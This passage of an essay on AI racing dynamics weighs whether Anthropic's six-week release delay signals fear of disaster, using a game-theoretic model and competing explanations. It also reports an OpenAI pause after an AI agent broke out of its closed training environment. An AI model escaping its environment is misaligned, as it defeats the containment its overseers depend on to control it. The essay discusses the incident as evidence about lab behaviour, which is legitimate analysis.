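A lab that slows down reveals only that it expected the benefits to outweigh the setback. Because the size of the setback is very uncertain here, the same announcement could come from a lab that is badly worried or hardly worried. Suppose Anthropic were one of three evenly matched labs in Gan's model, where each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.08 and enmity is 0.75. If the delay set it back by the full six weeks, its chance of winning would fall from 33 to 31 percent, a proportional loss of 7 percent. Under the rule for trading speed against safety, the delay would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance that things go well by at least about 5 percent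 proportionally, such as from 80 to 84 percent. If the setback were only three days, a rise from 80 to 80.3 percent would be enough.

Each of the three views of racing can also explain why Anthropic gave up six weeks. Anthropic may fear a shared disaster, as Amodei says. It may think six weeks will not decide anything, because nobody knows what would. Or it may believe it is far enough ahead to spare the time. There are also commercial reasons, since the company was preparing to go public and a serious security failure would have been expensive. It may also hope that a visible sacrifice will persuade rivals to make one, which is how restraint starts in several of the models.

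OpenAI's conduct is just as hard to interpret. Constantin reports that in September an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where it was being trained, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. Altman and Brockman say this came "at a real competitive cost". The pause suggests that a visible danger can outweigh the race for a while, but a lab might also pause because it cannot safely use a system that escapes, whatever its rivals are doing.

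A six-week delay announced by a company that may well be in front does not show why the company waited. Longer delays that set a lab back further would be better evidence. If a lab kept waiting after a rival had overtaken it, fear of disaster would be a much more convincing explanation than a comfortable lead or good publicity. If labs slowed only when others did, and sped up when others broke away, they would be acting like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.
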